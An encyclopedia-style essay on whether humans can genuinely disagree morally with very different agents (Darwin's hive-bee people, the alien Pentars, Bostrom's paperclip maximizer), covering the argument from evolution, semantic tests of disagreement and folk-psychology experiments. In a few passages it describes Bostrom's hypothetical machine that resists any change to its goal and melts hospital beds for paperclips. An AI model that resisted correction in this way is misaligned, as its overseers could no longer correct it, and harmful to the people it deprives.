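# Moral disagreement between humans and radically different agents, and the argument from evolution

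## The question and the argument in outline

Moral disagreement is a conflict between two parties over what is right or wrong, good or bad. Most of the philosophical literature concerns disagreement among humans, over issues such as capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat. A smaller part concerns parties with much less in common, such as a human and an alien, or a human and a member of a species that natural selection shaped quite differently. When the human calls an act wrong and the other party denies it, they may be giving opposite answers to the same question. They may also mean different things by "wrong", in which case they are not contradicting each other. According to one argument from evolutionary biology, opposite answers to the same question are unlikely on the most basic moral matters, whoever the other party is.

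The best-known example is Darwin's argument in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874) that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near to ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy. When it can remember and compare its past acts, it feels dissatisfied each time a lasting social instinct has given way to a stronger but brief one, such as hunger. Language then lets the community express its wishes, and habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to those wishes. These conditions do not determine what the conscience will approve of. Darwin compared the moral sense with the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different objects. His extreme case was the hive-bee. If humans were reared as hive-bees are, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty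 to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

Darwin's text can be read either way on whether such beings would disagree with us. He gives the bee a sense of duty and an "inward monitor" that would tell it which impulse it ought to have followed, which sounds a lot like our own notion of duty. But on one reading of his account, the monitor registers only which of the animal's own instincts is more enduring. If the bee's "ought" is about bee instincts and ours is about human ones, then a worker bee who says that she ought to kill her brother and a human who says that nobody ought to could both be right. They would not genuinely disagree, since that requires conflicting answers to the same question. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), illustrate this possibility with the seasons. An Australian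 who calls January a summer month does not contradict an American who calls it a winter month.

If the disagreement is genuine, humans have to face the thought that they would have believed the opposite if their ancestors had lived in hives, and some philosophers think this thought should shake our confidence in what we believe now. If the parties are talking past each other, that worry goes away, but we could no longer say that the bees were mistaken when they believed the killing was a duty. We could still call it wrong and try to stop it.

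### Three evaluators

Here, an evaluator is any agent that ranks actions or outcomes as better or worse and acts on that ranking. It need not have feelings or a word for "wrong". Three imaginary evaluators will come up repeatedly.

The hive-bee people come from Darwin. Later writers take his passage to be about a species with a different evolutionary past, although his word "reared" suggests upbringing. Darwin did credit natural selection with the worker-bee's hatred of her brothers, because the hatred served the community. On this reading, the hive-bee people have human intellect, language and a conscience, along with the morality of a hive. They are our evolutionary counterparts, beings that make moral judgements but whose species evolved under different conditions.

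The second evaluator is a Pentar. Sarkissian and colleagues invented the Pentars for an experiment on how ordinary people think about moral disputes. They told participants to imagine a race of extraterrestrials with a psychology very unlike ours, who have no interest in friendship or love and whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. A Pentar does make moral judgements, or at least seems to. In the experiment, it regards killing a child as permissible.

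The third is a superintelligent machine, meaning one whose intellect is far better than the best human brains in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom described such a machine whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. He used the example to argue that artificial minds need not share human motives. The machine got its goal from its designers, perhaps by mistake, rather than from natural selection. Bostrom does not describe it as judging anything right or wrong, so it is the hardest of the three to imagine taking part in a moral dispute.

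### Basic values, objectivism and the claim about evolution

An evaluator's basic values are what it values for its own sake, rather than as a means or because of some factual belief. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "final goals" in much this sense, and defends the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If he is right, intelligence alone will not lead the paperclip machine to adopt human values.

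Suppose that a worker among the hive-bee people kills her brothers only because she believes that idle males will eat the winter stores and starve the hive. She would stop if she learned that the stores were ample. Her disagreement with a human critic would then be about food supplies, and their basic values might be the same. The case is interesting only if she would carry on, because she values the killing for its own sake. She could value it this way even if selection favoured the instinct because it benefited the hive. Selection probably favoured parental love too, as Darwin thought, but parents do not love their children as a means to having descendants.

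Moral objectivism is the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone feels or believes. In *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, Klenk (2018) also defines these truths as necessary, so they would have held even if humans had evolved in hives. An objectivist can therefore say that the hive-bee people are wrong about killing brothers, provided that they and we are asking the same question.

Objectivism's rivals reject different parts of it. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of some group or speaker, and many would say that the bees are right by their standards and we are right by ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) counts Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong among relativism's current defenders. Non-cognitivists deny that moral convictions are beliefs and take them to be more like desires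 or dislikes. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains, two people disagree morally when their attitudes clash, for instance when they have desires that cannot both be satisfied. Error theorists such as John Mackie think that there are no moral facts and that every positive moral claim is false, including the bees' and ours.

In Klenk's modest version of the claim about evolution, a significant proportion of human moral beliefs are products of human evolutionary history. His example is bravery, which was plausibly useful to our ancestors and which people admire across a wide range of societies. He reports that virtually everyone in the debate accepts two corollaries: our moral beliefs would have been different if our evolutionary history had been different, and objective moral truths, if there are any, played no causal part in producing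 our moral beliefs. Hull's *Tracking the Moral Truth* quotes a stronger claim by the philosopher Sharon Street, that evolutionary forces played a "tremendous role" in shaping the content of human evaluative attitudes.

Even the strong version is not enough for an argument about disagreement, because evolved traits need not be shared. Tooby and Cosmides, in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, hold that evolution produced both the psychological universals of human nature and the genetic differences that help make individuals vary. Inferring agreement from evolution therefore requires showing that basic values are among the universals. One also needs a theory of meaning, which biology does not supply, to conclude that agents who evolved differently would mean something different by "wrong".

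### The argument as a product

Two evaluators genuinely disagree about basic values only if two things are true of them. Their basic values conflict, in the sense that nobody could act fully on both rankings. And when they express those values in words like "wrong", they are addressing one question. So:

P(genuine disagreement) = P(values conflict) × P(one shared question, given that values conflict)

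So far this is ordinary probability theory. The argument adds the claim that a shared origin lowers the first factor and a different origin lowers the second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives a genetic argument for the first half in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Brains contain complex adaptations, which depend on many genes working together and have to evolve one gene at a time. If gene B does nothing useful without gene A, selection will not favour B until A is nearly universal in the population. The members of a species should therefore share their complex machinery. A further premise is that basic values come from that machinery.

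The second half of the argument concerns whether agents whose minds work differently can still disagree. According to Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), two parties can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing (a common referent) and could be wrong about it. A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer meet neither condition. They do different things, and there is no proposition that one accepts and the other rejects. Yudkowsky calls it an extreme position to view a fellow human this way, and recommends against it.

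Some invented numbers show how the product behaves. They represent degrees of confidence, since there is no sample of alien species from which to estimate frequencies. Suppose the chance that two humans' basic values conflict is 0.05, and the chance that they both still mean the same thing by "wrong" if their values do conflict is 0.9. The product is 0.045. For a human and a Pentar, suppose a conflict of basic values is nearly certain, at 0.98, but the chance that they mean the same thing by "wrong" given that conflict is only 0.04. The product is about 0.039. It is small in the first case because a conflict is unlikely, and in the second because a shared meaning is unlikely. A product of two probabilities can never exceed the smaller of them, so the argument allows one factor to be high in each case, as long as the other is low.

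The argument concludes that disagreement in basic values is improbable. This does not cast doubt on ordinary human disputes. People who differ about the death penalty because they differ about its effects can genuinely disagree, but the formula does not count their disagreement because their basic values need not conflict.

The hive-bee people are a much harder case for it than the Pentars. They are different enough from us for a conflict of basic values to be likely. But on Darwin's description they are also social animals with sympathy, memory, language, public opinion and a conscience, so they share a good deal with us that might allow a word like "wrong" to keep its meaning. With invented values of 0.7 for the first factor and 0.6 for the second, the product is 0.42. To avoid results like this, the second factor has to fall sharply as soon as the first begins to rise. If it fell only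 as fast as the first rose, so that the two always summed to one, the product would still reach 0.25 when both were 0.5.

The figure of 0.9 for the two humans raises a further difficulty. The second factor is the chance that two evaluators share a question *given* that their basic values conflict, and some theories of meaning imply that such a conflict prevents them from sharing one. Yudkowsky comes close to this view. He imagines two people, Bob and Sally, arguing about abortion, and has Bob remark that if their moral frames of reference differed in a way that nothing could resolve even in principle, they would both be mistaken in thinking that they meant the same thing by "right". Anyone who accepts that should replace 0.9 with something close to zero. This strengthens the conclusion but removes half of evolution's role in the argument, because any two evaluators with conflicting basic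 values would talk past each other, whatever their origins. Someone who thinks that "wrong" gets its meaning from its role in deciding what to do will instead set the second factor high, perhaps even for a Pentar, and most of the dispute about radically different agents is over how high this factor should be.

### The reply

The main reply is that it seems coherent to suppose that the hive-bee people, or the Pentars, or our own species, have mistaken basic values. If those values are mistaken, they are the wrong answer to some question, and anyone who says so must be addressing that same question.

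This supposition can be called a mistaken-values scenario. The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose objection prompted *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, defended something close to it in the comments under the essay. He wrote that Bob and Sally could disagree even if one or both were impervious to rational argument, because the concept of morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. If only brain surgery could change Bob's illogical view, Chappell would still say that Bob was mistaken. But Chappell's Bob is irrational and the hive-bee people need not be, so to cover their case the reply has to allow for evaluators who reason faultlessly from the wrong starting point.

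The argument from evolution concludes that genuine disagreement about basic values is improbable. A coherent scenario can still be improbable, so the reply could succeed in showing that such disagreement is coherent without refuting this conclusion. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a 2012 thread on the forum LessWrong, drew this distinction when he considered whether "justice" might have no content on which people could agree. He allowed that this was conceptually possible but thought it improbable in practice among humans, given their psychological unity, though he said encounters with aliens were "another story".

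A coherent scenario may not even be possible. Someone who understands Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, can coherently suppose that it is true or that it is false, but one of those suppositions is impossible. If basic moral truths are necessary, as objectivists hold, a scenario in which our own species has mistaken values might likewise be easy to suppose but impossible.

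The reply can still weaken the argument in another way. How people can sensibly use a word is evidence of what it means. If a competent speaker can wonder whether *any* evaluator's basic values are mistaken, including her own, then "wrong" probably does not just mean "contrary to the values that evolution gave the speaker". That would directly undermine the case for a low estimate of the second factor, for the Pentars as much as for the bees, and the estimate would need some other defence.

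## What makes a moral disagreement genuine

How likely a human and a Pentar are to disagree depends partly on what counts as disagreement. Even if two parties disagree only when they give conflicting answers to the same question, it still matters whether the conflict has to be in their beliefs, in their desires or plans, or in their views about how to use a word. A human and a paperclip machine could clash over what to do with some steel without having any conflicting beliefs.

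### From disagreement to shared meaning

Much of the modern debate goes back to a story in R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals, who have a word they use as he uses "good", to commend people and actions. He commends people who are meek and gentle, while they commend people who are bold and burly and who collect more scalps than average. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the story's stereotypes of native peoples but retell it because so many philosophers have argued as Hare did.

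Hare thought that a missionary and islanders who call different things "good" plainly disagree, and he concluded that the word must mean the same on both sides. If its meaning depended on what people apply it to, the missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". Both sides could then be right, so they would not be disagreeing. Since the two sides share little except the practice of commending, Hare took this to support non-cognitivism.

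Hare infers from two parties' disagreement that they mean the same thing. A. J. Ayer accepted the same link but reasoned in the other direction. On his theory, someone who calls thrift a virtue does not contradict someone who calls it a vice, and he concluded that people never really dispute about questions of value. The argument from evolution similarly infers that a human and a Pentar probably do not disagree from the claim that they probably mean different things by "wrong". Both this inference and Hare's fail if two parties can disagree while meaning different things.

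### Four tests

One test for disagreement, which can be called the contents test, is whether two parties accept contents that cannot both be true. If Jane believes that eating meat is wrong and Eric believes that it is not, one of them has a false belief, just as one of them would if they disagreed about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this picture of disagreement to moral realists.

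The reference test requires that the parties' words pick out the same thing and that each party could be wrong about it. Yudkowsky sets the same requirements in his essay on moral error. The second requirement excludes words that apply to whatever a speaker chooses. Two people who agree about abortion also pass the reference test, so passing it is not enough for disagreement. But if "wrong" picks out the same property for both parties, and one says an act has it while the other denies this, the contents of their claims conflict and they pass the contents test as well.

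Hare's missionary and islanders pass the reference test only if two groups can use a word with the same referent even when one group misapplies it on a huge scale. On charitable theories of interpretation, speakers' words refer to whatever makes most of what they say true, so the missionary and islanders fail the test. A realist can reply that something other than charity fixes what "good" refers to, and that the islanders are wrong about which people are good.

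The attitude test comes from Charles Stevenson, who distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of two people who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other at a quiet one. They may agree about every fact, but they disagree in attitude because no choice would satisfy both and at least one of them wants, needs or tries to bring their attitudes into line. Stevenson thought that the clash of attitudes makes a dispute moral, though moral disputes nearly always involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, a union and a company may argue over the cost of living as well as wages.

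Allan Gibbard's version replaces desires with plans. For him, thinking that one ought to turn left at a junction means planning to turn left if one finds oneself there. According to *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* (Bex-Priestley and Shemmer 2017), his first definition is that two people disagree in plan when they plan incompatible actions for the same circumstances.

Plunkett and Sundell add a usage test, under which two parties can disagree about how to use a word. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, have tasted the same chili and know how hot it is. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. Each may be speaking truly by a different threshold for "spicy", and they are negotiating which threshold to adopt. The choice matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. Another of their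 examples is an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides knew the horse's record, but they used "athlete" for different concepts, and each argued for its own.

### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

If the argument about Secretariat is a genuine disagreement, it is a counterexample to Hare's inference, because the two sides mean different things by "athlete". Plunkett and Sundell think such cases are very common. In their view, disagreement requires that the parties accept contents, which may be beliefs or plans, that place rationally incompatible demands on them, but their sentences need not state those contents.

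Plunkett and Sundell apply this to a moral case adapted from the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. Bob, from Earth, means by "morally right" roughly "maximizing overall utility". Chris comes from a distant planet where the same words mean something like "in accord with Kant's categorical imperative". Bob says lying to promote human happiness is often morally right, and Chris says it never is. Both claims are true, given what each speaker means. But Bob and Chris have incompatible views about which concept people should use in deciding how to treat others and what to hold them responsible for. Plunkett and Sundell add that the two would have disagreed about this even if they had never met.

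Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, reach a similar conclusion without treating the dispute as one about words. They distinguish a disagreement, which consists of incompatible beliefs, from a dispute, which is an exchange of words. In their example, whose characters come from a video game, Kano, a visitor from another world, says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. She then learns that "conscious" in his language means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because Kano's view implies that one may torture a conscious being that can speak and Sonya's implies that one may not. If Kano had instead used "torture" to mean playing with something, they would not have disagreed.

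*Moral Kombat* therefore argues against the reference test but not the contents test, provided that the contents are what people believe rather than what they say. Elliott and Isserow use this to defend analytic naturalism, a theory on which moral words get their meaning from their role in a community's moral outlook. Suppose Sonya's and Kano's communities have different outlooks, so that "obligatory" means something different in each. Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano denies it. She presumably also believes that people usually have weighty reasons to give that are unrelated to self-interest, and he presumably denies that too. These beliefs conflict, and neither person needs the other's moral concepts to hold them.

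This works only if the two outlooks connect in similar ways with reasons, motives and social life. Elliott and Isserow contrast Kano's people with a community that calls an action "right" only if it involves significant cardiovascular activity and "permissible" when it involves going to the gym. These people seem to be just talking about exercise. So although the argument does not require shared moral meanings, it does require much shared psychology, which agents with a different evolutionary history could also lack.

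The usage test has a similar limit. Bob and Chris can argue about which concept they *should* use, but "should" might also mean different things to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection, and Plunkett and Sundell concede that their account seems to have the most trouble with disputes over the most basic evaluative words. Once the meaning of "should" is in doubt, the usage test is not enough by itself. Either the parties have conflicting beliefs about some question they share, which takes us back to the contents test, or each only wants people to talk in a different way, which is a clash of attitudes.

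### The three evaluators

Suppose a human objects to the hive-bee people killing their brothers, to a Pentar's view that killing a child is permissible, and to a paperclip machine melting down hospital beds for steel. Suppose also that the machine can produce English sentences, in which "should" only marks the option that leads to the most paperclips. The table gives a rough verdict on each pairing.

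| Test | Hive-bee person | Pentar | Paperclip machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible contents | Probably passes | Doubtful | Fails |
| Shared referent and possible error | Depends on what fixes reference | Doubtful | Fails |
| Clash of attitudes | Passes | Passes if the Pentar wants the killing | Passes |
| Dispute over usage | Probably passes | Doubtful | Fails without a shared "should" |

The hive-bee people are a fairly good example of genuine moral disagreement because they tie a word like "duty" to remorse, public opinion and decisions, much as we do. They and their human critic therefore probably have conflicting beliefs about what there is most reason to do. It is harder to say whether "duty" also has the same referent for both. If its referent depends on which acts people apply the word to, the hive-bee people may be referring to something else. If it depends on the word's role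 in guiding conduct, they may be referring to the same thing as their critic and be wrong about it.

Whether the Pentar and the human genuinely disagree depends largely on details that the original experiment left out. If "permissible" means something like "results in no fewer pentagons" in the Pentar's language, the human can agree that killing a child results in no fewer pentagons, and their judgments do not conflict. Their attitudes need not clash either. A Pentar that thinks killing a child is permissible may have no wish to kill one, so both could get what they want. Their attitudes clash when the killing would produce pentagons, or when someone proposes a rule against it.

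The machine is the clearest case. It says that the beds should become paperclips, and the human says that they should not. Both statements can be true, because "should" refers to a different property for each of them. The human can even accept that melting the beds would yield the most paperclips. Their beliefs are compatible, but they pass the attitude test because the machine is determined to use the same steel that the human is determined to keep as beds.

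The machine might also care how people use "should", if a change in usage would persuade them to hand over the beds. People can have a real dispute even when they have an ulterior motive. Plunkett and Sundell point out that a couple who need to buy a car can still be arguing about whether Subarus are good cars. But if the machine says that people should adopt its usage, it again means only that doing so leads to more paperclips. The human might agree with that, so the two need not disagree.

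### What this does to the argument from evolution

A different evolutionary history could give the parties different concepts or make their words refer to different things. On the contents and reference tests, either difference could lower the chance that they share a question, which is the second factor in the argument's product. On the attitude test, the meanings of their words hardly matter. The shared question is what to do, and two evaluators whose basic values conflict already give incompatible answers to it.

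The second factor would then be close to one. With an invented figure of 0.98 for the chance that a human's values conflict with a Pentar's, the chance of disagreement between them rises from about 0.04 to nearly 0.98. For two humans it rises only from 0.045 to about 0.05. The argument's point about shared human psychology still holds, but its conclusion about radically different agents is reversed, because the stranger an evaluator's values are, the *more* likely that evaluator is to disagree with us. Anyone who wants to keep the original conclusion has to show that a clash of attitudes is not enough for genuine disagreement.

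### Whether a clash of attitudes is enough

There is a good case that conflicting desires and plans are not enough for disagreement. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer describe two badminton players who each want and plan to win. They cannot both succeed, but it would be odd to say they disagree. The same goes for Yudkowsky's paperclip and pencil maximizers, which would come into conflict as soon as materials ran short.

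Stevenson's extra condition, that somebody wants the attitudes to match, excludes the badminton players, but it also excludes real disagreements. If Annie thinks that she ought to smoke and Catherine thinks that Annie ought to quit, they disagree even if Catherine would be happy for Annie to keep her view. The condition also fails to exclude the paperclip machine, since people would very much want to change its goal.

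Gibbard treats the badminton players differently. Each would also plan to win if she were on the other side of the net, so their plans for any given position agree. But this explanation is hard to apply to a human and the machine. If being in the machine's circumstances includes having its goals, perhaps everyone would plan to make paperclips there. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer suspect that nobody could plan differently from anybody else if circumstances had to include all of an agent's mental states. If circumstances don't include goals, the human and the machine do have different plans, but it isn't obvious why that counts as disagreement. Gibbard himself says it could look like "a difference of personal characteristics, like having different hair colors".

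Gibbard answers that humans are social creatures who let other people do some of their thinking, so when a sensible friend chooses differently, it is worth asking what she knows. He accepts that this reason to consult others can disappear, and that if two parties have no way left to work toward agreement, there may be no point in treating how to live as something they disagree about. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer object that two people with entrenched views on abortion still disagree, which seems right. Gibbard's concession is plausible for the paperclip machine, though, because nobody would reconsider the value of hospital beds on learning that the machine prefers paperclips.

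Bex-Priestley and Shemmer propose that two parties disagree if and only if they have different attitudes and a shared project gives at least one of them a reason to change theirs. On this view, people planning an evening together disagree when they prefer different restaurants, because their plan gives them a reason to settle on one. Badminton opponents who each want to win don't disagree, because the game gives neither a reason to stop wanting to win.

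Two experiments fit this proposal, although the same two philosophers helped run them. Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023), in *It's common sense*, told participants about two friends, Buba and Kiki, who want to spend the evening together and think going to a movie and going to a restaurant are equally good. Because their community despises indecision, each picks an option arbitrarily and forms an intention to pursue it. Of the 203 participants who said the friends' intentions differed but their views of the options had not changed, 85% said the friends disagreed. A second study asked instead whether the friends had changed their views about what *should* be done. Of the 300 participants who said they had not, but that their intentions differed, 82% said the friends disagreed. Participants who thought the friends' views had changed were less likely to see a disagreement (75% in the first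 study and 54% in the second). If disagreement required conflicting beliefs, we would expect them to be more likely to see one.

This is decent evidence that ordinary English speakers will call a clash of intentions a disagreement. It is weaker than the percentages suggest, since only 60% of the first sample denied that the friends had changed their views, even though the story states explicitly that they had not. Kürthy and colleagues acknowledge that Buba and Kiki are planning together, and that people who make different plans and act independently are a harder case. The human and the paperclip machine are harder still, because they share no project, except perhaps avoiding a damaging fight.

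Even a genuine clash of attitudes need not be a *moral* disagreement, as the restaurant example shows, so a defender of the attitude test has to say which attitudes are moral. Kürthy and colleagues mention the suggestion that "murder is wrong" might express a plan to feel guilt and remorse for committing murder and to blame others who commit it. The hive-bee people, who have a conscience, could have such attitudes. The description of the Pentars leaves open whether they feel guilt or blame anyone.

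Restrictions like these make the attitude test more believable, but they also make it vulnerable to the argument from evolution again. Guilt, blame and a readiness to learn from other people's plans are plausibly traits of social animals, and an evaluator with a different origin might have none of them. Bostrom's paperclip machine has only its goal, so by this test a human could have every reason to fight it over the hospital beds without having a moral disagreement with it.

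## How people judge disagreements with aliens and distant cultures

Hare thought it obvious that the missionary and the islanders in his example disagreed, and philosophers who discuss such cases often rely on similar judgments about what an ordinary speaker would say. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested some of these judgments by describing moral disputes to members of the public and asking whether both sides could be right.

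Early results suggested that most people think only one side of a moral disagreement can be right. Shaun Nichols described two men arguing over whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and about 78% of participants sided with one of them rather than saying there was no fact of the matter. When Cecilia Wainryb and her colleagues asked children about a similar dispute, all of the five- and seven-year-olds and 94% of the nine-year-olds said only one party could be right.

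Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that people answered this way because they pictured two speakers much like themselves. Most of us would say that anyone who denies that a day has twenty-four hours is mistaken, but we might reconsider after thinking about planets that rotate at other speeds.

### The Mamilon and the Pentar

In the first study in "Folk Moral Relativism", 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. One of the student's classmates thinks the act is wrong, and a second judge thinks it is permissible. For some students the second judge was Sam, another student at their college. For others it was a Mamilon, from an invented warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, from an invented extraterrestrial species. The students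 then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. So the students tended to think that someone had to be wrong when a classmate disagreed with Sam, but leaned towards saying that a classmate and a Pentar could both be right. Individual answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about two points in each group.

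A second study, with 151 students in Singapore, produced the same pattern but a weaker effect. The identity of the second judge explained about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 16% at Baruch, and the result was only just statistically significant.

The remaining studies tested other explanations. When 61 students saw all three cases together, their averages were still 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, even though seeing them together could have made students embarrassed to treat the three judges differently. The students' answers depended mainly on who was judging the act, and it made no overall difference whether the person who did the killing or stabbing was American or Algerian.

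Students were less relativist about facts than about morality. In a study of 88 students at Duke University, the classmate and the Mamilon disagreed either about a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, or about a factual one, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter. The average rating was 3.3 for the moral disputes and 5.5 for the factual ones.

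The last study checked whether students had taken "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". It asked some of them whether at least one belief must be incorrect, and others whether at least one judge must lack a good reason. In the moral disputes, students were less willing to say that a belief must be incorrect (2.9) than that someone lacked a good reason (4.4). In the factual disputes, the pattern was reversed (4.7 and 3.0). Students were evidently not confusing truth with reasonableness. But this study and the one on factual disputes used only the Mamilon, so we can't tell from either how people interpreted the question about the Pentar.

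Beebe (2021) argues in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* that questions like these measure whether people think two judgments can both be true, not whether they believe in objective moral truth. An American who thinks that Americans should drive on the left is mistaken, but only because of a convention. Likewise, a relativist can say that when two people from the same culture disagree about stabbing, one of them must be wrong.

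This makes the experiments *more* useful for the question of whether humans and Pentars genuinely disagree, because the contents test requires judgments that exclude each other. Beebe also reports that, in the earlier research, Nichols described his two men as members of different cultures. If 78% of participants still took a side, cultural distance alone does not always make people say that both parties could be right.

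### Did the alien understand what happened?

A student who thinks that the Pentar could be right may not be a relativist. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suggest that participants assumed that the Mamilon or the Pentar had misunderstood the act. For example, a Mamilon might suppose that the passer-by had consented to the stabbing as part of a ritual. The two judges would then be talking about different acts, so both could be right even if moral relativism is false.

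Sousa and colleagues first repeated one of the original studies with 615 American adults and got averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. They then asked participants what they had assumed about the second judge. Participants mostly agreed that a fellow American would have understood the victim's aversion to being harmed (5.7 out of 7). They were less sure that the Mamilon would have (4.5), and tended to doubt that the Pentar would have (3.4). The doubt about the Pentar was natural, since participants had read that Pentars feel neither pleasure nor pain.

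Participants who assumed that the second judge had understood this were also more likely to say that somebody must be wrong. But this explains only part of the effect. The average for the Pentar was 1.5 points lower than for the fellow American, and still 1.1 points lower after the researchers controlled for two assumptions about what the second judge understood. Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that the rest could come from misunderstandings they did not control for, some other feature of the design, or real relativism.

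Their next two studies changed the design. The father now kills a *healthy* child whom he finds *physically* unattractive, and the student stabs an *innocent* person *against their will*. The second judge thinks the act is not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants could answer that only Sam, the American critic, is correct, that both judges are correct, or that there is no truth of the matter. The second study had 244 participants. The third had 238, used only the stabbing, and varied what Pentars can feel and whether they understand that humans dislike being stabbed because it hurts.

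| Second judge | Only Sam is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American (Study 2) | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Mamilon (Study 2) | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Pentar without feelings (Study 2) | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Pentar with human feelings, who understands (Study 3) | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Pentar without feelings, who understands (Study 3) | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Pentar without feelings, who does not understand (Study 3) | 48% | 34% | 18% |

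The Mamilon no longer made a significant difference, but the Pentar still did. In Study 2, 53% sided with Sam, which was not significantly more than half. But in Study 3, clear majorities sided with Sam against a Pentar who understood what being stabbed is like for humans, even when the Pentar had no such feelings itself. Sousa and colleagues conclude that people had been reacting to the alien's failure to understand the act rather than to its different moral outlook.

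This is good evidence that misunderstanding matters, but it doesn't show that a different outlook has no effect. The new descriptions do not mention pentagons, and participants learned that Pentars lack friendship, love, pleasure and pain, but not that they value anything else instead. So the studies did not test how people judge a dispute with an alien whose basic values openly conflict with ours, which is the case the argument from evolution is about.

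Feelings may also matter more than Sousa and colleagues allow. Their analysis combined the two answers that did not side with Sam alone. When the Pentar understood the act, 6% of participants said that *both* judges were correct if it had human feelings, compared with 23% if it had none. These percentages represent roughly 5 and 18 people, so the result would need repeating.

The last two studies returned to the Mamilons. This time a Mamilon called Baako carries out the act himself, and his tribe approves, but an outsider says it is wrong. When Baako kills a healthy child for being unattractive, 88% of participants in the first of these studies and 92% in the second said the outsider was correct. When he kills a child who is suffering from a deadly, contagious disease, 58% and 37% did. Responses to the stabbings also differed. In the second study, 81% agreed with the outsider about an unjust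 stabbing, but only 43% did when the stabbing was a rite of passage and 47% when it was a punishment for robbery. Sousa and colleagues take this to show that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong when they see it as unjust.

However, participants judged the outsider's claim, and nobody asked them whether Baako's people were mistaken. They could consistently agree that the killing is wrong whatever the Mamilons think and also believe that the Mamilon word for "wrong" means something different.

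### Disagreement when neither side has to be wrong

None of these experiments asked participants whether the two parties disagreed. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, asked some participants this question and others whether at least one party had to be incorrect. In their story, Sam tells a classmate that Dylan did nothing morally wrong when he stabbed the passer-by. Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In other versions, Jim interrupts two Mamilons or two Pentars instead.

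In the first experiment, some of the 248 participants rated whether at least one of the judgments must be incorrect, and others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". In the second experiment, Jim's reply no longer included the "No", and 521 participants were asked directly whether the speakers disagreed.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Fellow student | Mamilon | Pentar |
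|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one must be incorrect | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Experiment 1: appropriate to say "No" | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Experiment 2: one must be incorrect | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Experiment 2: the speakers disagree | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

People were almost as ready to say that Jim disagrees with a Pentar as that he disagrees with a fellow student, but they were much less sure that either Jim or the Pentar had to be incorrect. A third experiment, with 299 participants, found a similar gap for a moral dispute with a Pentar (5.1 for saying "No" and 3.7 for incorrectness). It found no significant gap when the Pentar claimed that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter (5.6 and 5.2).

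Khoo and Knobe conclude that people can judge that two sides morally disagree without thinking that at least one of them must be saying something false. If they are right, ordinary speakers do not require a disagreement to pass the contents test.

Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the averages don't show how many people would have given both answers. The gap between the questions looks larger for Pentars than for fellow students, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance in the second experiment and well short in the first. The objection about misunderstanding applies here too. If the Pentars have not grasped that the victim was unwilling, Jim can sensibly say "No" to correct them, and a participant might call that a disagreement.

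To explain how two people can disagree without either being wrong, Khoo and Knobe look at what speakers do when they assert something. On their account, an assertion is a proposal to change what the people in a conversation take for granted, and two speakers disagree if those people could not accept both proposals. If Cody says that John ate some of the cookies, Sally can reply, "No, John ate all of the cookies." Cody's sentence is literally true if John ate them all, but Cody was also proposing to assume that some were left, and Sally rejects that.

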